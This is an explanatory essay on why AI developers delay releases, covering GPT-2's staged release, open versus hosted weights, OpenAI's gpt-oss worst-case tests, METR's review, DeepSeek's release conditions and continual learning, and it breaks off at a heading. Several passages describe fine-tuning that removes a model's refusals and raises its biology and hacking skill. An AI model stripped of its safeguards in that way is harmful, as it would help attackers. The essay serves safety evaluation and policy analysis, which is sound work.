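# Why AI developers delay releasing continual learning, open weights and other capabilities

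## What does it mean to delay an AI capability?

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) often do not offer the public a capability they already have or could soon finish. Some keep it for their own staff. Others open it to a few approved organisations, or release a weaker version first and watch how people use it. The capability may be a whole model, a downloadable copy of one, a new function such as operating a web browser, or the ability to keep learning after release. The delay may last weeks or have no end date.

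GPT-2 is an early and well-documented case of a delayed release. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) introduced it as a language model trained on 8 million web pages. The model predicts the next word from the words before it, and can write whole pages by doing this repeatedly. OpenAI published a technical paper, some samples and a much smaller version, but withheld the full model, saying people might misuse it. The company released the full model nine months later.

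### What a developer can hold back

Training a language model produces a large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how the model behaves. The full GPT-2 has 1.5 billion of them. Anyone with a copy of the weights and a powerful enough computer can run the model without asking the developer. With hosted access, the developer keeps the weights on its own servers. Users send text and receive text back through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software make the requests.

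*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François et al., 2024) describes a model as consisting of datasets, code and weights, any of which a developer can publish without the others. A model has open weights if anyone may download, run and modify the weights, even if the training data and code stay private. It is open source if the developer also publishes the code and the information about the data that outsiders need to study the model and rebuild it. The term "open source" fits AI awkwardly because it comes from ordinary software, where it is clear which files are the source code. For a model, the source code could be the training data or the weights themselves. GPT-2 eventually had open weights but was not open source, because OpenAI published only a subset of the training text.

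Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset. For instance, OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews and could then have it write a review with a chosen star rating. When a developer releases a model's weights, anyone can fine-tune the model, including for purposes the developer never approved.

A model on its own only turns an input into an output. The harness is the software around it that supplies tools, memory, permissions and a loop in which the model can act. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin et al., 2024) makes much the same distinction between a model and a system. Its example is ChatGPT, whose first version combined the model GPT-3.5 with a content filter. A developer can therefore add a function to the harness, or leave it out, without changing the model's weights.

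A memory feature is part of the harness, the software around the model. It stores notes or past chats for the model to read later, and if the user deletes them, the model behaves as it did before. Continual learning makes lasting changes to the model's weights based on what it encounters in use, without retraining from scratch, so deleting a note would not undo them. Basdevant and colleagues observe that, for trained models in general, there seems to be no trivial way to remove a piece of information from the weights without training again.

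### From fully closed to fully open

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges the ways of releasing a model into six levels, based on systems that developers publicised between 2018 and 2022. The examples in the table below are Solaiman's. The last column follows from who holds the weights at each level.

| Level | What outsiders receive | Example | What the developer can still change or withdraw |
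|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or an announcement with chosen samples | DeepMind's Gopher | Everything, including whether to admit that the system exists |
| Gradual or staged | One version or component at a time | GPT-2 in 2019 | The timing and content of later stages |
| Hosted | Input and output through the developer's own interface | Midjourney | The model, its filters and anyone's access |
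| Cloud-based or API | Requests from the user's own software, sometimes fine-tuning | GPT-3 at its first release | The same, and also rate limits and single functions |
| Downloadable | A copy of the weights | Meta's OPT-175B | Later versions only; existing copies stay as they are |
| Fully open | Weights, code, data and documentation | EleutherAI's GPT-J | Later versions only |

The main difference between ways of releasing a model is whether people use it through an API or download it. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can quickly replace the model, tighten a filter, close an account or shut the service down. It can also watch for risky behaviour, because every request passes through its machines. The developer can do none of this with a copy on someone else's computer, and the computer's owner can also weaken or disable the safety controls that came with the model.

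Staged release differs from the other levels because it is a schedule, which can pass through several of them. OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, for example, moved from hosted to API access after seven months. Developers can also gate most levels by choosing who gets access. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, whereas anyone may download OpenAI's gpt-oss models. Solaiman considers gates unreliable for downloads, because people who have the file can pass it on without the developer seeing. In 2022, for example, Stability AI offered its image model Stable Diffusion as a hosted service first, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

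A developer that hosts a model still loses some control over it and its outputs, though less than if it released the weights. Outsiders worked out the sizes of the GPT-3 models by sending requests through OpenAI's API, and some attacks on a model require only the ability to query it. A developer also can't recall text that a user generated before it closed their account.

Control also has drawbacks, and many of them fall on outsiders. Researchers can test a hosted model only in the ways its owner permits, so biases and faults may go unnoticed for longer. Solaiman's framework centres on the conflict between openness, which spreads power that would otherwise collect in a few rich companies, and closedness, which makes misuse easier to limit. She found no agreed standard for resolving it.

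### Nine months of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI said it feared that people could use the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others, post abusive or faked content on social media, and produce spam and phishing messages (phishing tricks people into handing over passwords or money). It acknowledged that some researchers could already reproduce its results, and said it was withholding the model to limit how many organisations did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the consequences. OpenAI called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and promised to revisit it in six months.

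A plan for further releases came only in May, when, as MIT Technology Review reported, OpenAI revised its stance and adopted what it called a staged release. The model came in four sizes. The smallest, with 124 million parameters, had appeared in February; versions with 355 million and 774 million followed in May and August, and the full 1.5 billion in November. (OpenAI's early posts count the smaller three as 117, 345 and 762 million.)

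OpenAI justified the May release by citing several factors, including how easily different users could get coherent text from each model size, how much human help the writing needed, what uses people had found so far, how strong the demand for beneficial uses was, and how soon others would replicate the model. The last factor mattered a good deal, because OpenAI judged that many groups could already train something comparable to the 355-million-parameter version, so withholding it would have protected little.

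Meanwhile OpenAI gave the larger versions of GPT-2 to outside partners under a legal agreement. It reported that four were working with the model by August. Cornell University studied how readily people believe machine-written disinformation, and the Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism at the Middlebury Institute studied its use by extremists. The University of Oregon built tests for bias. The University of Texas at Austin examined whether software could still recognise GPT-2's text after someone fine-tuned the model.

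In the Cornell research, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had selected some of the GPT-2 samples to imitate how a disinformation campaign would work, so the 72% reflects human selection as well as the model's output. In a later survey, which OpenAI reported in November, readers rated credibility on a 10-point scale and gave the 355-million version 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI cited the small gain of 0.19 points between the last two as a reason to release the full model.

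That argument is about marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with available tools. It is sound but limited, because the tool people already had was the 774-million-parameter model, which OpenAI itself had published in August. In a staged release, each step lowers the marginal risk of the next, so small increases in risk can add up to a large one that nobody assessed as a whole.

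The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on four ideological positions (white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism) and found that it could produce synthetic propaganda for each. Extremists could therefore use the model this way, but OpenAI wrote that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had found discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases. It added that it could not be aware of every threat. The public had also had access only to the smaller versions, and had had the 774-million-parameter one for about three months.

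Detection went less well. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, but in August OpenAI had estimated that a system in real use would need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.99%. If a detector also misjudged 5% of human writing, it would wrongly flag 50,000 out of a million human posts, compared with 1,000 for a detector with 99.9% accuracy. Fine-tuning the model lowered the detection rate further, and text from larger models was harder to classify. But detectors became more accurate and more robust when they were trained on the output of larger models, which gave OpenAI a defensive reason to publish the full model.

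### Replications and critics

Other groups built similar models without waiting for OpenAI's release. By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. Like OpenAI, several developers withheld larger models. Hugging Face, a company that distributes models, decided against releasing the large version; the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington held back the larger sizes of their own model, Grover; and the startup AI21 Labs published only a small variant of its text generator.

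Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt the 1.5-billion-parameter model and put the weights online before OpenAI did. *OpenGPT-2*, a post by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues that appeared after the August release, describes how they did it. The students had no earlier experience in language modelling. They adapted the published code of Grover, collected their own version of the training text by following links from Reddit, and estimated that the computing cost about $50,000. They argued that withholding the model protected nobody because so many people could rebuild it, and that publishing it would help defenders because large language models were also the best tool for recognising machine-written text.

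The post supports the claim about ease better than the claim about harm. Google donated the computing. The comparison with GPT-2 used perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts a text), which was similar on most datasets, but did not test how far readers believed the output. Still, the delay was meant to slow replication, and two students had managed it in months. Their dataset was still being downloaded close to 500,000 times a month in 2023, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

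Critics had objected from the beginning. According to Wikipedia's article *GPT 2*, a February 2019 piece in *The Verge* argued that OpenAI had exaggerated the threat, and Anima Anandkumar, a professor at Caltech and a research director at Nvidia, said there was no evidence that GPT-2 could cause the harms OpenAI described. She called OpenAI's refusal to release the full model "malicious BS" and the opposite of open. An open letter in *The Gradient*, an online magazine, called for the model's release and compared the danger to that of Photoshop, which had let anyone make convincing fakes and had not ruined society.

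Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI in 2019 and later moved to Anthropic, looked back on the decision after five years. In a passage quoted in *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024), he says that forecasts of AI risk based on a good understanding of the technology do eventually come true, but that forecasters have been bad at predicting when, at what scale and how severely. Willison added that by then anyone could train a GPT-2 class model for around $20. That price is for the smallest version (Willison, 2024, *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*), but training costs have clearly fallen.

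Neither side can prove its case from GPT-2. Nobody knows what would have happened if OpenAI had published everything in February 2019, so the lack of visible misuse fits three explanations equally well: the danger was small, the delay helped, or the harm came later and in forms that nobody traced. The episode does suggest that when others can rebuild a model for $50,000, one developer can hold it back for well under a year. The period may be longer for a model that costs far more to rebuild.

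It is also unclear what would have made OpenAI stop. In August the company said that a partner's finding, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model, could change its plan. The partners then reported that GPT-2 could write propaganda, and detection was still too weak to rely on alone, but OpenAI went ahead with the release. By November other developers had published larger models, and OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule to give the field a test case of a complete staged release.

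### Five reasons for not releasing

Misuse is one of five reasons a developer may hold back a capability, and it is the one OpenAI gave in 2019. Announcements tend not to distinguish between these reasons. Later sections sort each case by them.

A developer may delay a capability because it does not yet work well enough. OpenAI reported that GPT-2 produced reasonable samples about half the time on familiar subjects and sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. Researchers tolerate such faults in an experiment, but a company that sells a service has to wait until they become rare, and adding safeguards will not shorten that wait.

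A developer may also delay a capability that works because it costs too much to serve. Every request to a hosted model uses the developer's hardware, and customers may not be willing to pay a price that covers the expense. Cost is a much weaker explanation for unpublished weights, because people who download a model pay for the hardware they run it on.

A developer may delay releasing a capability because it judges the capability unsafe. Outsiders can examine that judgement if the developer states what harm it expects, who is likely to cause it, and how much risk the release would add to what already exists. The reason no longer applies when safeguards improve, when tests show less danger than the developer feared, or when somebody else releases an equivalent.

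Solaiman notes that developers withhold training code and technical details because of competition and intellectual property as well as misuse, and outsiders can't tell which reason applies just from seeing that something is missing. GPT-2's training data is an example. In February, OpenAI withheld the weights, training code and dataset, citing only the risk of deceptive or abusive text. It released the weights in November, but the announcement did not include the dataset. Fear of misuse can hardly explain withholding the dataset once the finished model was public. Competition, copyright or privacy might, but OpenAI gave no separate reason.

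Finally, a government may have asked or ordered the developer to wait. This played no part in the GPT-2 delay; OpenAI only urged governments to monitor the technology more systematically. The developer cannot end this kind of delay alone, as it can the others, and the delay may last longer than the reason for it. Clark, in the essay that Willison quotes, warns that governments seldom give back a power once they have it.

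A developer can have several reasons for one decision. A company that offers its model only through an API can monitor for misuse, charge for each request and keep the weights from its rivals. Solaiman had trouble separating such reasons when she charted releases up to 2022. Her chart showed that after GPT-2, developers closed more of their language models, especially the powerful ones from large companies. She wrote that greater care about risk could explain the pattern, but that the chart also reflected how many large companies had become able to build such models and close them. The event that ends a delay is often better evidence of the reason for it than the announcement that began it. A release that follows a successful test of new safeguards suggests that safety was the obstacle, while one that follows a competitor's launch within days suggests a different reason.

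## Why do developers delay or refuse to publish model weights?

A developer cannot take back a model's weights after publishing them, so it has more reason to hesitate over releasing weights than over offering a hosted service. Publishing the weights also gives away something the developer could sell, so safety and revenue are often both reasons to withhold them. OpenAI gave a safety reason for delaying gpt-oss and then published the tests.

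### The two delays of gpt-oss

On 31 March 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the company's first open-weight language model since GPT-2. He repeated the promise at the TED conference and before a US Senate committee, according to ASCII.jp (2025). On 10 June he postponed the release from June to later in the summer, saying that the research team had done something "unexpected and quite amazing" that needed more time (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI is delaying its next model*, 2025). A month later he still had not said what it was, according to BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again* (2025). His explanation did not mention safety, and if it was true, the June delay was technical.

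On 10 July the press expected OpenAI's open-weight model within a week, with abilities close to those of o3-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. By 12 July Altman had postponed it again, this time with no new date, because the team wanted to run more safety tests and review "high-risk areas". The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) also quotes Aidan Clark, who led the research, as saying, "This one can't be deprecated." OpenAI regularly deprecates hosted models, retiring them and moving users to newer ones.

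OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b on 5 August, less than four weeks after the second postponement. Both models carry the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use and modification. The larger model has 117 billion parameters and runs on a single data-centre processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. The smaller one needs 16 gigabytes, which many personal computers have.

### Why a developer cannot take weights back

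Deleting published weights from a site stops new downloads there, but existing copies still work. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns that determined attackers could fine-tune the models to bypass refusals or to make them better at causing harm, and that OpenAI could then neither add protections nor revoke access.

A developer that has published a model's weights can release a safer version later, but it can't make anyone switch. Software companies can fix faults in products that run on other people's machines because most users want security updates. But a language model's safeguards restrict the user, so the people most likely to misuse the model have the best reason to keep an old or altered version.

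When people run published weights themselves, the developer doesn't see their requests, so it also can't learn from misuse the way a company running a hosted service can. A staged release like GPT-2's depends on learning something at each step before taking the next, and publishing the full weights can only be the final step.

A developer can't take back published weights, so they have to remain safe even under methods that don't exist yet. A hosted model has to be safe only until the developer next changes it. Two years after a 2025 open-weights release, someone may find a better way to fine-tune the model or build a harness that gets more out of it. Waiting therefore has value in itself, because the developer can still publish later. But some uncertainty always remains, so without a limit this argument would justify waiting forever. A developer that intends to publish needs to decide in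 advance what evidence would be enough.

### Testing the worst case before release

OpenAI tried to produce such evidence by attacking its own model. Developers of earlier open-weight models had mostly reported how often the model refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) objected that this measures the model as released, whereas a serious attacker would change it first. The OpenAI researchers therefore fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as possible in two high-risk fields, biology and cybersecurity, and tested the result without ever releasing the altered weights.

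They assumed an adversary who had technical skill, good training infrastructure and at least a million dollars for computing, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They made one version that no longer refused requests, and others with additional training in one of the two fields.

The researchers wanted to know whether the altered model would be dangerous in absolute terms, and whether it would add much to what people could already download. To answer the first question, they compared it with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below the "High" level of its Preparedness Framework, the company's safety framework. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. To answer the second, they compared the altered model with three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

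| Test of the fine-tuned model | Compared with human experts | Compared with o3 | Compared with open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little-known practical knowledge in biology | Above a strong individual expert, below experts' consensus | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | Below the median expert | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
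| Finding errors in unpublished laboratory protocols | Below a strong individual expert | Lower | Above all three |
| Long written answers about biological threats | Above the expert baseline | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Biology tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | Not reported | About level on average | Roughly 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | No human baseline | About 3 points lower | Not compared |
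| Attacks on a simulated computer network, without hints | No human baseline | Both scored 0% | Not compared |

In biology, the altered model did well on written questions but was worse than experts at working out why a laboratory procedure had failed. Much of its improvement came from no longer refusing and from better use of a web browser. In cybersecurity, the additional training made little difference. The original model had not refused the hacking tasks, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses in managing time, using tools and persisting with promising approaches.

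If weak general competence held gpt-oss back, a later open model could do much better at hacking just by being a better agent, with no specialised training. The cybersecurity result applies to one model in August 2025, so it is little reassurance about the open models of late 2026.

While OpenAI was still testing gpt-oss, the release of other open models reduced the marginal risk of publishing its weights. At first OpenAI mainly compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better. Then the Qwen and Kimi models came out, and OpenAI concluded that they were competitive with even the fine-tuned gpt-oss in biology.

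Wallace and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their study. They did not fine-tune the rival models, so they probably underestimated what those models could do and overestimated what gpt-oss would add. Other weaknesses would tend to make that estimate too low. Their training sets were small, their harness was simple, and most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for dangerous work. An attacker with better data or tools might get more out of the same weights. Some differences were also too small to separate from noise. They did no adversarial training for the framework's third category, an AI system's ability to improve AI, because they considered the model far from the High level there.

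They also warn against relying only on comparisons with existing open models, because small increases could add up and push open models past the High level. GPT-2's staged release raised the same problem within one company, but here the increases come from many companies, none of which is responsible for the total.

### What the outside reviewers checked

OpenAI asked three outside parties to review the method: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang, and METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI says it acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers marked as most urgent. Among other changes, it added a new test of laboratory troubleshooting and replaced an outdated virology test.

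METR, which had made 17 of the recommendations, later published its own account (METR, 2025). OpenAI counted nine of the 17 as adopted, while METR's table lists eight. The difference may come from a request for clear criteria for the High level, which METR considers only partly addressed.

That request matters more than the count suggests. o3 had already exceeded expert baselines on three of OpenAI's four biology evaluations. The exception was ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find errors in published protocols. METR therefore thought that ProtocolQA might largely decide whether OpenAI classed a model as High. OpenAI said that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or the procedure for registering them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how far o3 was below the threshold for High, although they can see that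 the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored below o3 on most tests.

METR's review was also narrow by design. OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and it did not ask METR whether publishing the weights was a good idea. The threat model left out actors with more resources, such as a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model for legitimate work and then publishes the new weights for others to build on. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval for its post. At OpenAI's request, METR removed one reference to an unpublished draft, but METR says its conclusions did not change.

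The tests are still fairly good evidence that gpt-oss added little to the dangerous abilities already available from open models in mid-2025, but they are weaker evidence that it was safely below an absolute limit, because OpenAI set that limit itself and kept it private.

### Can safeguards survive fine-tuning?

Developers train models to refuse unsafe requests, but further training can undo this. With modest effort, Wallace and colleagues reduced gpt-oss's refusal rate on unsafe prompts to nearly 0% while keeping its performance on a general science benchmark. They used OpenAI's own training tools, which few attackers have. But once one person publishes a modified model, anybody can download it, and people have already published "uncensored" versions of many open models.

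A developer can instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. OpenAI filtered hazardous biosecurity material from the training data of gpt-oss and roughly halved several biology datasets. To test the reduction, it compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without it. The two models did about equally well in biology, so OpenAI found no substantial effect from the reduction.

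O'Brien, Casper and colleagues were more hopeful in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), arguing that filtering training data builds safeguards that resist tampering. Both results can be right, since a model trained on half of a biology dataset still learns a good deal of biology. A stricter filter might do more, but a model with a web browser can still look up what it never learned.

Some developers now reduce a dangerous skill before release. The Bulgarian news site Actualno, in *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* (2026), reports that Alibaba and Tencent have released advanced models with reduced offensive cyber ability. This could be harder to undo than training a model to refuse, because an attacker would have to restore the missing skill instead of just unlocking it. But attacking software draws on much the same knowledge as writing and repairing it, so removing too much would make the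 model less useful for programming, while removing too little would leave an attacker with most of what they need.

Published safety figures often don't measure what a model will do after an attacker modifies its weights. The French company Mistral AI says that its open-weight Mistral Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious cyber requests, the highest rate it has measured among open models. But that figure describes the model as released, the kind of measurement that Wallace and colleagues criticised. It would be useful to know the model's refusal rate and level of skill after a capable attacker had spent a week modifying the weights.

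Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach the High level if progress continued at a similar pace, and wrote that safe releases would then need new methods. Until someone demonstrates such a method, a developer whose model would be dangerous if it stopped refusing harmful requests has few choices. It can withhold the weights, remove the dangerous ability as far as possible, or argue that the release adds little to what others have already published.

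### The case for publishing weights

Developers cannot take back weights they have published, which worries safety teams but is valuable to users. A hospital or ministry that has downloaded a model knows that the developer cannot withdraw it, raise its price or change its behaviour. Any technical measure that let a developer take weights back from criminals would also remove honest users' guarantee that nobody will take theirs.

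Published weights help research a great deal because outside scientists can study a model's internal workings, alter it, and repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same version. The owner of a hosted model may replace it halfway through a study. Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, is the most common starting point for researchers who build smaller fine-tuned models, according to *Why China can't quit 'open' AI* (Thorbecke, 2026).

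Open weights also help safety research, because researchers need a model's weights to independently repeat a test such as OpenAI's worst-case study. Open models can serve as defensive tools too. OpenAI later fine-tuned gpt-oss into gpt-oss-safeguard, two models that sort content by a policy the user supplies. Because OpenAI added no biological or cybersecurity data, it judged that its earlier worst-case findings still applied.

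Blaze Media's *Open-source AI is pitched as freedom. What's really in the box?* (2026) points out that even the developers of the leading open-weight models mostly do not disclose their training data and code, so researchers cannot fully audit how the models were made.

A more practical benefit is privacy, because an organisation that runs a model on its own servers does not have to send confidential records to another company. OpenAI made this point about health care, where privacy and cost can rule out a hosted service. On HealthBench, a set of realistic medical conversations, the open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored 57.6%, compared with 59.8% for the closed o3. A clinic could get most of o3's performance on this test while keeping patient records on its own servers.

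The largest open models are hard to run locally, however. The smaller gpt-oss model fits on an ordinary computer with enough memory, but all the examples in Mistral Large 4's documentation use eight graphics processors. Most people will still need a hosting company to run the largest models. They can choose among several, which is an advantage over a closed model, but they still have to send their data to another company.

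When any company may run the same model, competition among hosts also pushes its price down toward the cost of the hardware and electricity. Blaze Media reported in July 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost about four cents per task on certain benchmarks, less than a twentieth as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and less than a fortieth as much as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Open weights explain only part of such gaps, because the models also differ in quality and DeepSeek designs its own to be cheap to run.

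One argument for open weights is that they keep power from being concentrated in a few companies. If a few companies hold all the strong models, each can refuse to serve a customer or competitor, and a failure at one affects everyone who depends on it. More than 20 companies, including Microsoft and Nvidia, made this argument in a July 2026 letter urging the US government not to restrict open-weight models. GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026) notes that both firms profit from open models, which increase demand for Microsoft's cloud services and Nvidia's chips. On the other side, Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, which sells closed models, wrote that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism". The interests on both sides are a reason to check their arguments, but the one about single points of failure is sound regardless of who makes it.

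The same argument applies to national independence. Most countries have no frontier developer, so without open weights they would have to rent AI from a foreign company, under rules set by a foreign government. Thorbecke cites Singapore's government as one that has built on Qwen. CNAS (2026), a think tank in Washington, argues that widespread use of Chinese open models creates a different dependence, because it spreads security vulnerabilities and the Chinese Communist Party's ideology into foreign systems even if Beijing does nothing. A country that holds the weights can't be cut off from that version, but it still relies on the original developer for the next one and inherits any flaws or slants from the training.

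These benefits are strongest where even the worst-case version of a model would do little harm. If a model could give an attacker real help, its developer might preserve some of the research benefit by giving selected scientists deeper access on its own servers, but those scientists would still depend on the developer.

### What weights earn, and what they give away

Companies also publish weights because doing so can be profitable. Outside programmers adapt the model to new hardware, fix problems and build products around it. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, told GZERO Media that this gives the original company an ecosystem it did not have to build alone, which particularly helps a firm trying to catch or displace a market leader. A free model also puts pressure on the leader's prices. Thorbecke argues that Chinese releases have weakened the advantage that American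 companies hoped to gain from their enormous spending on infrastructure.

A developer loses fewer sales by publishing its weights if it lacks the hardware to serve all its customers. The Beijing company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 17 July 2026. Three days later it stopped accepting new subscriptions because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. It still published the weights within the month, as planned. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) explains that other organisations could then run the model on their own computers, spreading it far beyond Moonshot's infrastructure. Moonshot gave up some sales, but it could not have served all of those customers itself. US export controls on advanced chips put many Chinese developers in a similar position.

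A developer that publishes its model weights gives away its product. The American programming start-up Cursor, valued at $29.3 billion in late 2025, built its Composer 2 model partly on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Downloads do not pay for training. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, Meinhardt and Nong (2025) judged the long-term viability of Chinese companies' open-weight business strategies to be uncertain.

This suggests that challengers publish their weights because they have little revenue to lose and can gain a lot of attention. As their models improve and investors begin to expect a return, closing the models becomes more attractive. Several Chinese developers behaved this way in spring 2026. MiniMax listed its shares in Hong Kong in January, and on 18 March it released M2.7, the first model whose weights it withheld, as ciw.news reported in *MiniMax closes its weights as China's open-source era fades*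 (2026). Z.ai kept GLM-5-Turbo closed, and Alibaba offered Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.5-Omni only as hosted services.

ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* (2026) attributes these decisions to financial pressure. By its estimate, investors from the Gulf states had put about $100 million into MiniMax and Z.ai, compared with about $15 billion into Anthropic and OpenAI. A company with so much less capital has to cover more of its costs with revenue from customers.

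Chinese developers' shift to closed releases was selective and, in some cases, short. By July 2026, MiniMax's M3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 were among the strongest downloadable models. In December, Alibaba published the weights of Qwen4-35B-A3B, a small model by current standards. Chinese developers seem to decide model by model, so a single closed release is poor evidence of a permanent policy change.

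### Meta and Mistral

Meta was the best-known Western publisher of weights when it was releasing its Llama models, but it has since withheld some weights and published others. In April 2026 it followed Llama 4 with Muse Spark (Axios, *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang*, 2026), and kept that model closed. In August it released Muse Glimmer with open weights, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called for lower US barriers to open models (Hindustan Times, *Meta's newest open-weight AI model 'Muse Glimmer' launched*, 2026). Meta kept Muse Spark closed even though it earns most of its money from advertising and so would lose fewer sales by giving away weights than a company that sells access to its models. These decisions do not show whether safety or competition mattered more, but they suggest that Meta now decides whether to publish weights separately for each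 product.

Mistral waited about three weeks to publish the weights of Mistral Large 4, a model with about a trillion parameters. On 6 October 2026 it offered the model as a preview through its API and promised the weights by the end of the month. It published them on 29 October, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4* (2026).

During the 23-day preview, Mistral was the only company that could sell the model. It could also watch how people used the model and fix faults while this was still possible. The licence protects some of Mistral's revenue after the preview, because anyone may retrain the model and use it commercially, but a company offering it to others as a service needs a separate commercial licence. By contrast, DeepSeek released R1 under the permissive MIT licence in January 2025, and cloud providers could sell access to it independently of DeepSeek. Mistral's terms preserve most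 of the benefit for users who run the model themselves, but limit price competition between hosts.

Mistral acknowledged that the model could make real attacks easier and said it had adapted the safeguards. It also gives a specialised variant to selected partners, including the security company Orange Cyberdefense. Mistral therefore accepted a risk that OpenAI had tested for in 2025 and found to be small in gpt-oss. Mistral had just raised €3 billion, which gave it commercial reasons to keep its promise. It said its model was the best Western open-weight model on one widely used index, behind Chinese open models.

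### DeepSeek's conditions

No Chinese developer that kept its weights closed in spring 2026 gave a public safety argument for doing so. DeepSeek gave one in December, in a policy that TechNode describes in *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). The company rates each model separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. When it considers releasing a model's weights, it tests the model without the safeguards of its hosted service, because people who download the weights won't have them. Inc. Russia describes the policy's three levels in more detail.

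| Level | Ability in a given risk area | Condition for publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight models | Standard checks |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight models, but below leading closed ones | Further risk analysis, mitigation and approval by an internal ethics committee; possibly a staged release |
| L3 | Equal to or above leading closed models | Documented evidence of a sufficient safety margin below the company's red lines |

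If DeepSeek cannot show that margin for an L3 model, it may delay the weights, release another version instead or restrict some abilities. It judges hosted access separately, so it could sell a model through its website and API while withholding the weights. The policy does not withhold the weights of any particular model, and DeepSeek says it remains committed to open weights. Delo.ua's *DeepSeek ограничит доступ к своим самым мощным моделям ИИ из-за риска кибератак* (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, lists DeepSeek's reasons for that commitment as transparency, local control of data and faster research.

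The lower two levels depend on what other developers have done. Each time somebody publishes a stronger model, the L1 limit rises, and DeepSeek can release more without further analysis. The procedure therefore builds in the gradual accumulation that Wallace and colleagues warned about. The red lines at L3 could stop it, since they are meant to be absolute. But DeepSeek says they rest mainly on expert judgement, and it documents the safety margin internally, so outsiders face much the same difficulty that METR had with OpenAI's thresholds. Chinese developers have also rarely published such evidence. Actualno cites an October 2026 count by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found published safety test results for only 3.6% of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies.

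The Chinese government may add its own conditions. Shen (2026), in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, reported in July that policy analysts thought a regulatory change could be close. Xi Jinping encouraged open source in a speech that month, but Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi also called in the speech for AI to remain secure and controllable. Webster argues that Beijing has not decided how to balance the two.

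DeepSeek's policy would also suit a company that wanted to earn more from its best models. Inc. Russia notes that withholding the weights of the strongest models could make business customers more dependent on DeepSeek's cloud services. If DeepSeek sells hosted access to an L3 model but keeps the weights, safety and profit will explain the decision equally well. Publishing the red-line analysis, or releasing an open version that lacks only the dangerous ability, would be evidence for the safety motive, because either step would require a sacrifice that withholding the weights purely for profit would not.

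## Is continual learning being withheld, or is it not ready?

OpenAI had finished or nearly finished models when it delayed GPT-2 and gpt-oss. It is less clear that any developer has a continual learning model to release. A partner at the law firm Trilegal wrote in an October 2026 column in the Indian newspaper Mint that AI laboratories will ship models that learn in use sooner or later, and that safety concerns are "probably" all that is stopping them. The columnist gave no evidence for this.

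No developer appears to have said publicly that it has finished a continual learning system and is holding it back. A company could have one and keep quiet, so other evidence has to come from published research, products already on sale and the cost of running a model that learns.

### Catastrophic forgetting

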